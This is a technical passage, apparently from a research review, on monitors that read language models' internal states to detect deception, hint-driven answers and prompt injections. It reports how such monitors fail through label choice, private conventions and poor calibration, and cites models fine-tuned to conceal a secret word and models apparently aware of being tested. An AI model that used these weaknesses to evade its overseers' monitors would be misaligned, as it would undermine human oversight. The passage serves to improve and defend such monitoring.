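In Denamganaï's second experiment, monitors had to choose between two accounts of a model's answer, one in which a hint drove it and one in which it came from the model's own knowledge. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, after a hint such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (X)". The hint had changed the answer in half the cases and matched the answer the model gave without it in the other half. In both cases, the transcript shows a hint that names a letter and a model that picks it. This does not show whether the hint caused the answer, so Denamganaï established the cause by running the model again without the hint.

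A monitor could score well just by attributing the answer to the hint whenever the hinted option was wrong, because hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the others usually pointed to the right one. This rule would score 0.82 on questions from MMLU. Denamganaï therefore also reported results for questions that the model got wrong even without a hint, where the rule scores 0.5.

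The reconstructor monitor that read Qwen's state showed no gain across all 388 cases and a gain of 3.4% on the restricted set, which was not significant. For either model, no monitor that read the explanation, or the state through the reconstructor, gained more than 8%. None of the explanations at the tested token position mentioned the hint.

A logistic-regression probe trained to separate the two kinds of case did find the information in the same states. Its AUROC was 0.73 and 0.72 on Qwen's two question sets, and 0.87 and 0.76 on Gemma's. On the restricted set of MMLU questions, it reached 0.84 for Qwen, though on only 14 questions. Denamganaï also chose, from nine token positions, the one where the Qwen probe scored highest, which inflates its scores somewhat.

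The reconstructor and the probe both compute weighted sums of the same numbers. The probe did better because it learned its direction from examples labelled for this question, whereas the reconstructor's direction came from two sentences about hints. This is good evidence for training on the question one wants answered, but it does not show that a discriminative monitor is better than a generative one. Denamganaï did not fit a generative monitor to the same labelled states. Such a monitor, with one Gaussian per label, might have done as well as the probe, since Dakhmouche and colleagues' density ratios roughly matched a probe when both used labelled states.

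The two measures are not quite comparable either. The probe's AUROC does not depend on a cut-off, but the reconstructor's accuracy comes from picking the higher-scoring of two accounts in each case, which amounts to a fixed cut-off of zero on the difference between their scores. If the wording of one account always gave it the higher score, the reconstructor would get exactly half the cases right, even if the size of the difference carried information about the hint. A handful of labelled cases would be enough to set a better cut-off and check whether it does.

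Bazzani and Mossing ran a related test on Qwen3-8B, in which a small square marked the supposed answer. A language-model judge read the explanation of the model's state at the last square, along with 48 other labelled explanations, and estimated whether the mark had influenced the model. The judge's accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training iterations, and none of their changes to the autoencoder helped.

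Bazzani and Mossing suggest that states may hold little information about what the model would otherwise have done. Denamganaï's probe results contradict this for the state just before the answer. But the probe did little better than chance on states at the end of the hint, roughly where Bazzani and Mossing read theirs, so the choice of position may explain the different results.

### Why good reconstruction does not certify the words

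Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score, including the fraction of variance explained, can guarantee that an autoencoder writes trustworthy descriptions. If the verbaliser swapped the words "toxic" and "polite" in its descriptions, and the reconstructor swapped them back first, the reconstructions and the variance explained would stay the same. But anyone who read the descriptions would mistake toxic for polite and vice versa.

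The proof covers any one-to-one relabelling σ of the texts. If AV is the verbaliser, AR the reconstructor and σ⁻¹ the step that undoes the relabelling, then

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

where ∘ means that the function on its right acts first. The relabelling cancels out, so a score that depends only on the whole round trip cannot detect it. The reconstructor monitor has the same weakness. A developer who entered the label "toxic" would get the predicted state for "polite", and the monitor would pick the wrong label.

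The theorem shows what is possible, not what training usually produces. Starting from English summaries makes a wholesale relabelling unlikely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French only slightly reduced the variance explained.

Smaller private conventions do occur. Dingeto trained autoencoders on artificial stories whose true content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on some false statements. A reconstructor trained separately mostly ignored them but still relied on the true ones, which suggests that the two parts of the original autoencoder had developed a private code.

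Denamganaï tested whether private conventions could explain the failure on near-misses by running each model's reconstructor on the other model's explanations. On Qwen's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor gained 18.1%, about the same as Qwen's own reconstructor. On Gemma's explanations in their original wording, Gemma's reconstructor gained 12 points more than Qwen's. Private conventions can therefore make explanations harder for another model's reconstructor to use, but both autoencoders fail on near-misses even with their own reconstructors, which share the conventions.

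Denamganaï also cites an experiment in which researchers started an autoencoder from deliberately implausible summaries. It eventually explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one, but a language model classified only 0.7% of its claims as plausible, compared with 7.6% of the normal one's.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the same distinction in philosophical terms in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that a text can contain enough information to pick out a state while describing it wrongly. Their main example is a set of explanations that described Claude as believing it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had supported this reading by showing that such explanations became rarer when the test prompts were more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only registered how artificial the prompt looked would change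 in the same way. "Believes it is being tested" and "has noticed an artificial prompt" are near-miss labels too, and in this case no transcript can show which is true.

### Bringing the score closer to the question

Longer training does not reliably help. Bazzani and Mossing tracked how useful the explanations were for several tasks, and they improved on all of them over the first 100 iterations. After that, the explanations became less useful for working out how the model had solved a maths problem or when a passage of prose was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace details useful to a human auditor with details that matter more for rebuilding the state.

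Rewarding accuracy directly worked better. For 50 iterations at the end of training, a language model checked the explanations against the text and its likely continuations, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, and most other abilities stayed about the same. A similar reward applied throughout training reduced false claims mainly by making the explanations vague. Denamganaï proposes going further by training autoencoders to tell true accounts from near-misses, but has not tried it.

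Another approach is to remove irrelevant parts of the state before describing what is left. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) worked with models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's state from the fine-tuned model's state and gave the difference to a verbaliser, which revealed the word for most of the models. Training on such differences improved results for models left out of training. Whatever the two states share cancels, as identical predictions did in the toy calculation, but the method requires a second model that differs mainly in the property of interest.

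Dingeto changed the monitored model instead. During training, small linear classifiers read chosen facts from the model's states, and their errors counted towards its loss, so it learned to keep those facts easy to read. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, new probes then detected chosen words with an AUROC of at least 0.95, up from about 0.78. A new verbaliser stated that content correctly less than half the time, up from almost never. The developer must also decide in advance which facts to make readable.

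## How the list of candidate labels changes the answer

Near-miss accounts are hard for a reconstructor because it predicts the details poorly. But the list of candidate labels affects the answer even when a monitor models every label perfectly, because Bayes' rule divides by a sum over the labels on the list.

### Adding a label

In the toy example, deceptive states follow a bell curve around +1 and honest ones a bell curve around −1, and a state of 0.5 has a 0.73 probability of being deceptive. Suppose the developer adds a third label, "joking", whose states follow a bell curve around +2 with the same variance, and treats all three labels as equally common. The state is as far from +2 as from −1, so its density under "joking" is also 0.130. The posterior probability of "deceptive" falls to

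0.352 / (0.352 + 0.130 + 0.130) = 0.58

Neither the state nor its density under "deceptive" has changed. "Deceptive" is also still 2.7 times as likely as "honest", because that ratio depends only on those two labels. A new label can rank first, as "joking" does for every state above 1.5, but it cannot reorder the old labels as long as their relative base rates stay the same. It can more easily affect an alarm that depends on a fixed threshold. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever the posterior exceeds 0.7, adding "joking" stops the alarm for this state by lowering the posterior from 0.73 to 0.5. The effect is much smaller with realistic base rates. If only 1% of states are jokes, the posterior stays at 0.73.

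Synonyms distort the posterior in a different way. Suppose the list is "deceptive", "dishonest" and "honest", and the first two describe the same states. With equal base rates, each synonym gets 0.42 and "honest" gets 0.16. Neither synonym reaches one half, but their total of 0.84 is higher than the original 0.73 because deception now has a combined base rate of two thirds. Setting the base rate to one quarter for each synonym and one half for "honest" restores the total to 0.73.

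*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem in language models that answer multiple-choice questions by picking the most probable string. A right answer can lose because the model splits a fixed amount of probability among several ways of saying the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC". *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that this cannot change the prediction when all the unlisted strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. A generative monitor's conditional densities avoid the problem, since a state can be likely under both "deceptive" and "dishonest". Synonyms compete only once Bayes' rule turns the densities into a posterior.

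### When the right label is missing

Now suppose the list contains only "deceptive" and "honest", and the monitor receives a state of 6. As with the earlier state of 10, it assigns "deceptive" a posterior close to 1 (0.999994), although fewer than one deceptive state in a million lies that far from the mean.

A logistic-regression probe gives the same probability, but a developer can run a density check alongside it to test whether a state is familiar. The model that chooses the label doesn't also have to do this test.

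The simplest check rejects any state that lies too far from every label. In the toy example, a limit of three standard deviations from the nearest mean rejects the state at 6 and only about 0.1% of ordinary states. The alternative is to add a background model, which acts as an extra label for "anything else". Suppose it is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 4, and has a base rate of 1%. Its posterior is then 0.998 at 6 and 0.004 at 0.5, where the posterior for "deceptive" stays at 0.73.

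For real states, Luo and colleagues' unlabelled network could serve as the background model, but its error could be meaningfully compared with a label's error only if both networks were trained similarly. UniSteer's empty description avoids that problem. Either way, a background model fitted to ordinary text may also assign a low density to a strange state, so the developer would still need the absolute check.

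Absolute checks can fail badly with deep generative models. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow-based model, which computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles. They measured density in bits for each of the 3,072 numbers that make up an image, where fewer bits mean a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits, while images of house numbers, which the model had never seen, averaged 2.39. Over a whole image, this difference makes the density of a typical house-number image about 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. Two other types of model also assigned higher densities to the house numbers, but a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher densities to CIFAR-10 images.

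They attribute the effect partly to how widely each dataset varies. Suppose a monitor fits a Gaussian to states of 4,096 numbers, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every direction. Unfamiliar states with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 lie closer to the peak, so their log-density is on average 1,536 higher than that of the training states. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) similarly describes the favoured data as "simpler" than the training set.

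The following year, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) introduced a typicality test in response, which flags unusually high densities as well as low ones. The test detected several of the datasets that plain density had missed. In the example, a familiar state has a squared length of about 4,096, give or take 91, and a narrow state has one of about 1,024, so the test would easily catch the narrow state. But an unfamiliar state of ordinary length would pass, whatever its direction.

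Kamkari, Ross and colleagues explain why these models never generate the images to which they assign such high density in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024). Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region that is extremely thin in many directions can have very high density and still contain almost no probability. Their method therefore combines the density with an estimate of the local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the model's data vary near the input. It matched or beat the best earlier detectors that used the same models. *Resultant* (2024) still called the fundamental causes unresolved, and researchers were still working on the problem in 2026 (*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*).

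All of these experiments used images, and density cut-offs may work better on internal states. In 2018, Lee and colleagues identified house numbers as unusual by measuring Mahalanobis distance on a CIFAR-10 classifier's features instead of on pixels. The 2026 paper also cites work on why the effect rarely appears in tabular data, which, like internal states, has no neighbouring pixels. I would still test any density cut-off on several kinds of unfamiliar states before relying on it.

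A reconstructor's score has a fixed scale, but this doesn't solve the problem. In the version that Blasi Núñez and colleagues use, 0 is a perfect reconstruction, −2 means that the predicted state is at right angles to the real one, and −4 means that it points the opposite way. Even when a short label like "toxic" is true, it predicts little of the state, so its score will be far from 0. The developer would therefore have to set the cut-off by scoring similar labels on states that they fit.

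### The wording of a label

Two phrases can refer to the same thing and still lead a monitor to predict different internal states. Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with Frege's distinction between what an expression refers to and how it presents that thing. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but reconstruction depends on which phrase the text uses.

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) measured how the wording of labels affects a classifier built on Stable Diffusion 2. The task was to choose the colour of one object in a picture of two, such as a strawberry and a banana. The bias score is 50 if the classifier picks the right colour as often as the other object's colour, and 100 if it always picks the other object's. Across 12 ways of phrasing the label, the score ranged from 60.5 to 82.0. The phrasing "a red strawberry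 in a complex scene" gave one of the lowest scores, and "a strawberry colored red alongside another object" gave the highest.

Averaging over several phrasings makes the answer depend less on any one of them. Qi and colleagues generated 30 pictures from each of eight templates, such as "a photo of a" and "art of the", before fitting the Gaussian for a class. A developer with a reconstructor could average the predicted states for several paraphrases.

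Some labels may also score well on almost any state. Holtzman and colleagues correct for a similar bias by reweighting each answer according to its prior probability in that kind of task. The equivalent for a reconstructor is to subtract each label's average score on unrelated states, which requires no labelled data. Changing as few words as possible between labels would also help. Dingeto found that when an edit changes more than the claim being tested, the claim's effect on reconstruction can look several times larger.

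A label's length matters because a more detailed label predicts more of the state. Suppose a model gives a deceptive answer about baking bread. Including the topic in the label reduces a reconstructor's squared error by 100, while correctly labeling the answer as deceptive reduces it by 2. The label "honest answer about baking bread" then beats "deceptive answer" by 98, even though it is wrong about whether the answer is deceptive, which is all the developer wants to know.

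Bayes' rule correctly compares broad and narrow labels if the monitor has the full densities. The density under "deceptive answer" covers every topic, including bread, and the narrower label has a lower base rate. But a reconstructor predicts only one state per label, so for "deceptive answer" it can at best predict an average over topics. The practical remedy is to write all labels at the same level of detail.

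### A label against its negation

Another option is to score each label against its own negation. Denamganaï argues that a monitor can then decide which applies by picking the higher score, without a cut-off, because exactly one of "toxic" and "not toxic" is true. Two specific labels, such as "asks about trademarks" and "asks about copyright", lack this guarantee because both can be false.

Separate yes-or-no questions also suit labels that overlap. A message can be toxic and also threaten a named person, but if the posteriors must add up to one, the two labels cannot both have a probability near one. Asking for the best true label does not help much, because uninformative labels such as "the model is processing text" are true of every state. Denamganaï measures how informative a label is by −log μ, where μ is the share of states for which the label is true, so a label that is always true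 scores 0.

With a negation, the answer no longer depends on how finely the developer divides the alternatives. In the three-label example, "not deceptive" has a base rate of two thirds, and its density at 0.5 is 0.130, the average of the densities for "honest" and "joking". The posterior for "deceptive" is again 0.58. It would stay the same if the developer split "joking" into ten kinds of joke, as long as the states and their overall frequencies didn't change.

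A negated label such as "not deceptive" is hard to model. It covers everything else a model might be doing, so no single predicted state represents it well. Text encoders also tend to treat a negation as a small change in wording. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) examined systems that compare texts by the cosine between their embeddings. In its data, a statement and its reversal shared about 72% of their combined vocabulary, while a statement and a faithful rewrite shared 6%. When the test followed this pattern, the reversal almost always scored as more similar than the rewrite, and the AUROC for telling agreement from reversal was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 settings and at most 0.04 in the others.

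Text embeddings can carry some information about negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" shifted the text embeddings of an image-caption model in a fairly consistent direction. The strength of the signal ranged from 0.65 for "not a" to 0.53 for "no". These results are for text encoders, but a reconstructor also has to turn "not" into a useful difference between two vectors. A developer should check that it does so on a few states whose label is known.

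### Ranking phrases against a whole vocabulary

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces Concept Lens, a reader that always ranks its candidate labels against the model's entire vocabulary. Earlier "lens" methods rank single tokens by how well they match an internal state, so they can find "black" but not "black hole". Concept Lens takes high-ranking tokens as first words and has the language model complete them into phrases. It then puts each phrase into a fixed prompt, which contains an instruction to keep the concept in mind followed by a sentence saying that Paris is the capital of France. The model's internal states at that last sentence, minus their usual average, give a direction for the phrase. Concept Lens compares this direction with the original state and ranks the phrase alongside every token in the vocabulary.

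Concept Lens was tested on 2,400 prompts that allude to a concept without naming it. For example, a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light should lead the model to represent "black hole" before it answers "event horizon". A reading counted as successful if the concept ranked in the top ten at any of a range of middle layers. The table shows averages over five language models. J-lens and R-lens are two token-ranking methods that Concept Lens can build on, and Template Lens is an older method with a fixed list of 38,400 concepts.

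| Method | Concept among the candidates | Concept in the top ten | Top ten if the researchers add the concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template Lens | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |

In most failures, the right concept was missing from the list rather than scored badly. Even a list of 38,400 concepts contained it only about a quarter of the time.

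The scores have no meaningful absolute scale, but ranking each phrase against the vocabulary partly makes up for this. If a developer offers one phrase and thousands of ordinary tokens match the state better, the phrase probably does not fit. In one pair of conversations containing the same remark, "humour or irony" ranked 3rd when the remark was sarcastic and 4,930th when it was sincere. This is only an illustration, and Gong and colleagues did not measure how often a rule based on rank would raise false alarms. They also caution that a model may solve a prompt without representing the intermediate concept.

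### The labels built into a probe

A probe has only one output, but it still depends on a list of labels, because its training set defines both the label and the alternative. Changing the alternative changes the probe. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, showed this with probes that detect instructions an attacker has hidden in the emails, files or web pages an AI agent reads. The usual negative examples are other moments from the same attacked conversations. Kale and Vishwanath added "clean twins", which are the same moments without the attack, and "look-alikes", which put a harmless notice in the attack's formatting, as further negatives.

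The table shows the median share of harmless cases that the same type of classifier flagged on six models, in applications it was trained on.

| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual negatives | 57% | 96% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| With both | 16% | 9% |

Each addition to the training data helped most with the kind of case it covered. The final probe, which also trained on plain-text attacks and more moments from clean conversations, still caught a median 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In new applications it kept false alarms low, but at the default cut-off it caught only 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for a standard probe. The developer of a generative monitor with a "no attack" label would also have to choose which harmless states to collect, because the label's density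 depends on them.

SingProbe, described in Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), sorts user requests into a longer fixed list of eight categories: sexual content, real-world crime and public safety, unethical behaviour, cybersecurity and manipulation of information, agent safety, politically sensitive content, animal abuse, and "Safe". Each category has its own yes-or-no loss, so a request can belong to several risk categories at once. "Safe" excludes all the others, and training penalises high probabilities for both "Safe" and the most likely risk. Because the probabilities don't have to add up to one, adding a ninth category would not automatically lower those of the other eight.

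Because "Safe" means "none of the seven risks", the existing training set probably labels many requests for personalised financial advice "Safe". To add a ninth category for such requests, someone would have to find and relabel them, or the probe would train on contradictory labels. Ant Group checks labels with several language models and pairs synthetic harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic, so the new category would need such pairs too. The developer would then have to retrain the probe and reset its cut-offs for each monitored model, and Ant Group has released versions for 29 models.

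The number of new examples could be small. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that with one to ten positive examples, adding many negatives worked better on average than keeping the two classes balanced. The existing training set could supply those negatives. Checkervarty's probes needed from 110 to more than 350 examples, depending on the concept, before more data stopped helping.

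By contrast, a text-conditioned generative monitor may need only a new phrase to add a label, and a Gaussian monitor may need only a new mean. The density for "Safe" would still cover these requests, but the new label's density should usually be higher for them because it is concentrated on them.

### The cost of each extra label

For each label, a linear probe on a state of 4,096 numbers needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, or about 65,536 operations for eight labels. SingProbe is larger but adds less than 0.5% to the overhead of serving the model.

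Suppose a generative monitor's network has 3.4 billion parameters, the size of Luo and colleagues' network for states this large. One prediction takes about two operations per parameter, or 6.8 billion. With eight labels and 20 noise samples for each, the monitor makes 160 predictions, which take about 1.1 trillion operations. Running a round trip for each label, with ten solver steps in each direction, takes about the same number of operations.

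| Monitor | Operations for eight labels | Extra for a ninth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 66 thousand | 8 thousand |
| Reconstructor with stored predictions | 66 thousand | 8 thousand |
| Gaussians with separate covariances | 134 million | 17 million |
| Diffusion or flow network, 20 predictions per label | 1.1 trillion | 136 billion |

Unlike a reconstructor, a diffusion classifier takes both the label and the noisy state as input, so the developer cannot compute its predictions in advance and has to run the network again for every new state.

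Dropping weak labels early reduces the number of predictions. For a dataset of 37 pet breeds, Li and colleagues tried every label 25 times, then tried the best five another 225 times. This took 2,050 predictions per image instead of 9,250, though it left only rough scores for the other 32 breeds. Each image still took 18 seconds on one graphics card.

An 8-billion-parameter language model uses about 16 billion operations per token, so scoring one state against eight labels takes as much compute as processing 68 tokens. That may be practical once per conversation, or for the few conversations already flagged by a probe that needs little compute. Scoring every token would take nearly 70 times as much compute as running the language model.

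## Whether the confidence can be trusted

A monitor can pick the right label from a list as long as it ranks the labels correctly. On live traffic, its scores must also be comparable across conversations, because the developer applies one cut-off, fixed in advance, to all of them. The developer may need a probability as well, to weigh the harm of a missed deception against the harm of a false alarm.

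Suppose that a missed deception is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Raising an alarm whenever the probability of deception is at least 1 in 10 then minimizes the average loss. In the toy example, with one deceptive state in a hundred, this policy raises an alarm for every state above 1.2. The policy depends on accurate probabilities. Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, proves that if the losses from the two errors are scaled to add up to one, inaccurate probabilities raise the average loss by at most the average gap between the estimated and the true probability.

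### What the calibration error misses

The expected calibration error (ECE) tries to measure that gap. If bin *b* holds *n*_b of the *n* predictions, it is

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |share of positives in b − average predicted probability in b|

A low ECE does not make a monitor useful. As *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a classifier that always outputs the base rate is perfectly calibrated. If 1% of states are deceptive, a monitor that outputs 0.01 for every state has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

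When positives are rare, the ECE can also hide large errors in the predictions that matter most. Suppose a monitor gives 9,900 conversations a probability of 0.001, which is about right, and gives the other 100 a probability of 0.9, although only 30 of them are deceptive. The alarms are wrong 70% of the time instead of the predicted 10%. Because they make up only 1% of the predictions, the ECE is still just 0.006, and researchers generally consider anything below 0.05 well calibrated. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes the same effect. A developer should also compare predicted and actual frequencies among the alarms alone.

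With little data, the ECE has the opposite fault. If a perfectly calibrated monitor gives ten states a probability of 0.5, the share of positives among them will differ from 0.5 by 0.12 on average, just by chance. The ECE counts this as miscalibration. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid bins altogether. They fit a function *g* that corrects the monitor's probabilities on one part of the data, and on the rest they average

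sign(g(p) − p) · (y − p)

where *p* is the monitor's probability and *y* is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. The average is large if the outcomes tend to lie on the side of *p* that the correction predicts. A poor correction can only lower the estimate on average, so a high value is good evidence of miscalibration.

### When the densities are only approximate

A generative monitor with the correct densities and base rates is calibrated, because Bayes' rule then gives the true posterior. The posterior is still correct if both densities are too high by the same factor, because the factor cancels.

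Errors in the estimated ratio between the two class densities add up over the dimensions of the state. A monitor that overstates the log density ratio by 0.01 in each of 4,096 dimensions overstates the log-odds by about 41.

Correlations between the numbers are a common cause of such errors. Suppose a state consists of ten copies of the toy example's single number, all equal to 0.5. The copies add no information, so the log-odds of "deceptive" are still 1 and the probability is still 0.73. But naive Bayes treats the ten numbers as independent, so it counts the same evidence ten times and gives log-odds of 10, or a probability of 0.99995.

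Every state's log-odds are ten times too large, so the ranking of states does not change. The AUROC stays at 0.92 and the monitor still classifies 84% of states correctly, but its ECE rises from 0 to about 0.14. Setting the right base rate does not correct the probabilities. If one state in a hundred is deceptive, a state's log-odds of 10 fall to 5.4, and the monitor gives a 0.996 probability of deception when the true probability is 0.027.

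Weak correlations also matter when there are many numbers. If *d* numbers all carry the same signal and each pair has a correlation of ρ, naive Bayes overstates the log-odds by a factor of

1 + (d − 1) · ρ

For 4,096 numbers and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is 42. Dividing the log-odds by 42 would restore this monitor's calibration. But no single divisor is enough if only some of the evidence is repeated. With ten copies of one number and one of another, naive Bayes gives the first number ten times too much weight relative to the second, which distorts the ranking as well as the calibration.

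Modelling the correlations helps only if the estimates are accurate. Stańczak and colleagues' Gaussian classifier had a full covariance for each label but still became overconfident as it used more numbers. The density ratios of Dakhmouche and colleagues had a low expected calibration error, probably because logistic regression set their weights.

A more flexible density model is another possible remedy. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) used normalising flows, which are invertible networks that turn images into Gaussian noise. They give the model's exact density for each image under each label, though that density may not match the data. *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (2020) reported high-quality uncertainties from such a classifier, with almost the accuracy of standard networks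 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. However, its loss was based on the information bottleneck, which trades off what the network keeps about the image against what it keeps about the label, so the result does not show that fitting the densities alone would be enough.

### Turning reconstruction errors into probabilities

Reconstruction errors are a further step away from probabilities, because they are not log-densities. They become log-densities only under a strong assumption. If states scatter around the prediction for each label independently and with the same variance σ² in every direction, then

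log p(a|c) = constant − E(c) / (2σ²)

where E(c) is the squared error under label *c*. With equal base rates, the posterior is then

p(c|a) = exp(−E(c)/T) / Σ exp(−E(k)/T)

where the sum runs over all labels *k* on the list, and the temperature *T* equals 2σ². In practice the assumption fails and nobody knows the right *T* in advance. Suppose the error is 1,000 under "deceptive" and 1,002 under "honest":

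| Temperature | Log-odds of "deceptive" | Probability of "deceptive" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.52 |

The probability even depends on whether the developer adds up the errors or averages them. If the developer divides both errors by 4,096, the size of the state, and keeps a temperature of 2, the probability drops to 0.5001. For a diffusion classifier, the right temperature also depends on the noise levels used. A reconstructor's cosines, by contrast, can differ by at most 2, so at a temperature of 1 neither of two labels can have a probability above 0.88.

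The developer therefore has to fit *T* on labelled states that the monitor did not train on, usually by minimising the cross-entropy loss. This is temperature scaling, one of several corrections that *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) says use a reserved calibration set. With two labels, it cannot change the ranking of states, so it cannot fix a score that ranks them wrongly. UniSteer's round trip can produce such a score when one label is broader than the other. Temperature scaling also removes some of the convenience of typing in a new label, because a temperature that suits "toxic" may not suit "threatens a named person", and the developer needs labelled examples of both to find out.

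Kumar's study shows how far raw scores from a generative model can be from probabilities. It used masked-diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked words instead of removing Gaussian noise. Two of them, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, labelled documents from six datasets, including news articles, court cases and toxic comments. For each label, the model read the document and a question such as "Does this document express gratitude?", followed by a masked answer. The score was

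u = log p(yes) − log p(no)

The raw expected calibration error (ECE) was typically 0.4 to 0.7, even though this score is already a log-odds rather than a reconstruction error and might be expected to need little correction. For comparison, always predicting a probability of zero would give an ECE of about 0.03 on the toxic comments, because only about 3% of the possible labels apply.

Kumar then used 200 labelled examples per dataset to choose a temperature between 0.5 and 2 and a cut-off τ between 0.1 and 0.9, with either one cut-off for all labels or one for each. The aim was to maximise F1, and the published results after tuning are F1 scores, so it is unknown whether the probabilities became any more accurate. The tuning gives no particular reason to expect it. The condition for accepting a label, that the logistic function of u/T is at least τ, is equivalent to

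u ≥ T · log [τ / (1 − τ)]

The temperature therefore just gives the search more cut-offs on *u* to choose from.

Replacing a single cut-off for all labels with the best cut-off for each label raised LLaDA's F1 from 21.5% to 24.6% on a dataset of 28 emotions. Kumar chose the separate cut-offs on the test data itself to find the upper limit. A RoBERTa classifier trained on the labelled comments reached 43.3%. Changing the cut-offs doesn't change how LLaDA ranks the comments, so most of the shortfall came from the ranking.

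Some errors came from the order of the labels in the prompt rather than from the document. When Kumar put all the emotions in one prompt with a masked answer for each, LLaDA assigned the first emotion to 99.4% of comments, although it applied to about 5% of them. Changing the order moved the error to whichever label came first. Temperature scaling cannot correct this because it rescales scores without shifting them. Asking about each label in a separate prompt removed the problem.

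### A generative loss without a density model

Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, changed the loss of an ordinary image classifier instead of modelling densities. For an image xᵢ with label cᵢ, the new loss is

−log [ p(cᵢ|xᵢ) / Σⱼ p(cᵢ|xⱼ) ]

where the sum runs over all images in the training batch. Ordinary cross-entropy has only the numerator. The new loss comes from Bayes' rule, p(x|c) = p(c|x) · p(x) / p(c). The network does not affect p(x), and its average prediction for label *c* over the batch approximates p(c). Minimising the loss therefore approximately maximises p(x|c), without anyone computing a density.

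Because of the denominator, a network can lower its loss on the cats only by giving "cat" a higher probability for them than for the other images in the batch. Giving "cat" a probability of 0.9 for every image results in the same loss on the cats as giving it 0.5 for every image.

Zhan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and under a mild condition, only the true posterior minimises the new loss. The same is true of ordinary cross-entropy, so the new loss can only have an advantage when data is limited. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 2,000 or 5,000 images and measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of the raw outputs. Focal loss, one of the five alternatives they tested, gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well.

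| Dataset | Training images | Generative cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | Focal loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 0.068 | 0.078 | 0.045 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.111 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 0.103 | 0.151 | 0.110 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 0.223 | 0.283 | 0.259 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 5,000 | 0.132 | 0.230 | 0.182 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 2,000 | 0.238 | 0.329 | 0.304 |

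The new loss gave the lowest ECE of the six losses in five of the six settings, and focal loss gave the lowest in the other. But even the lowest ECEs are mostly above 0.1. The researchers did not apply temperature scaling because small datasets leave few labels for fitting a temperature. The new loss's advantage might shrink if every network had a fitted temperature.

These results support the training objective, not density models, because the network is still discriminative. It outputs p(c|x) for a fixed list of labels, cannot take a new label as text, and has no density for checking whether an input is familiar. A developer could train a probe with the same loss, but the experiments covered only images.

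### How well calibrated probes are

Ordinary cross-entropy already rewards accurate probabilities. If 73% of states like the current one are deceptive, a probe that outputs 0.73 for them has an average loss of 0.58, the lowest possible. A probe that outputs 0.99995 has an average loss of 2.7, because its loss is very large on the 27% that are honest. In a logistic regression with no penalty on the bias, the average predicted probability exactly matches the share of positives in the training set.

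That guarantee covers only the training data. A probe with more weights than examples can still be overconfident on new states if its weights grow too large, and extra layers can make this worse. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on 600 examples per domain to predict whether a model's answers were correct. Logistic regression had the best calibration, and probes with one or two hidden layers had substantially higher calibration error in every domain.

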